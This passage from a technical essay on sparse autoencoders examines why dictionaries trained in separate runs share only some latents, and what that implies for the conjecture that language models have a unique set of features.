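That figure rules out a simple defence of the conjecture, in which the model has a finite pool of features, all equally easy to find, and each run finds a random selection of them. An overlap of 42% would then imply a pool of about 78,000 features. The chance that eight other runs all miss a given latent would be 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, far below the observed 35%. So some latents must be much easier to find again than others. The hard ones could belong to a very large pool of rare features, as Templeton and colleagues' position suggests, or they could be arbitrary divisions that other runs need not repeat.

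The training recipe also affects the overlap:

- Besides falling with width, it fell as more latents were active.
- It rose with longer training.
- It was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK, which may help explain why 94% of latents matched in the small L1 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared.

Part of the effect of width may come from incomplete training. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so wider dictionaries trained on the same amount of text are further from convergence. The latents that fired least often were also the most likely to be missing from other runs.

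Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words. A single run can evidently miss latents that a researcher would want.

These latents are interpretable, but that doesn't show that they match features of the model. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov et al., who restricted autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent could therefore pass such an evaluation even if its direction came largely from the random seed.

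Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to the loss having many local optima where training can settle. This explanation concerns the training method, so it would apply even if one particular set of features gave the lowest possible loss.

Later work has tried to make consistency easier to measure and improve. According to Suvorikova and colleagues, Song et al. argue that consistency between runs should be a main standard for judging dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues' own comparison method uses optimal transport and can detect shared content that one-to-one matching misses.

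Suppose every object is red or blue and square or round, all four combinations are equally common, and the four properties have perpendicular directions. A dictionary with two latents could divide the objects by colour or by shape, with the same error either way. If one run divides them by colour and another by shape, the latents for "red" and "square" have a cosine of 0.67. This is below the 0.7 needed for a match, so the runs share no latents, even though the model has exactly four features and both dictionaries cover every object. Partial matching would link "red" equally to "square" and "round".

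### Why failure to converge does not settle the question

That example has a true set of features by construction, but the runs still disagree. The true features are also known in Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes, but the features learned can change with dictionary width, since a wider dictionary can represent the combinations instead of the six features. In both cases, the instability comes from the objective or from having too few latents. The 2025 results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that ordinary training finds a unique set of features, but much weaker evidence against the existence of one.

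Some features may be impossible for a sparse autoencoder to find, however wide it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. If the ratio of their strengths is also fixed, the activations contain only one combined direction, and many pairs of directions add up to it. To separate the features, a researcher would need text in which one occurs alone, or would have to change one and observe the model's output.

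Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Two of those dictionaries may have learned similar latents partly for that reason, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a common set of features than it would be if the dictionaries had started from different seeds.

Dorrell cites a 2026 proof by Cui et al. that a sparse autoencoder can recover true features when they are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive cosine. The four-feature experiments on absorption fit this result, since training recovered independent features perfectly but failed once one feature implied another. The 2023 conjecture could therefore hold for some parts of a model and fail for its feature hierarchies.

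Evidence about the model's own features has to come from something other than the number of latents. One possible source is the distribution of activations. If two discrete, independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, only about 0.5% of the tokens with either feature have both, so nearly all the relevant activity lies along two separate directions. Activity for a continuous circular feature would be spread around the circle. A wide dictionary might split both kinds of feature into dozens of latents, but their activations would still be distributed differently.
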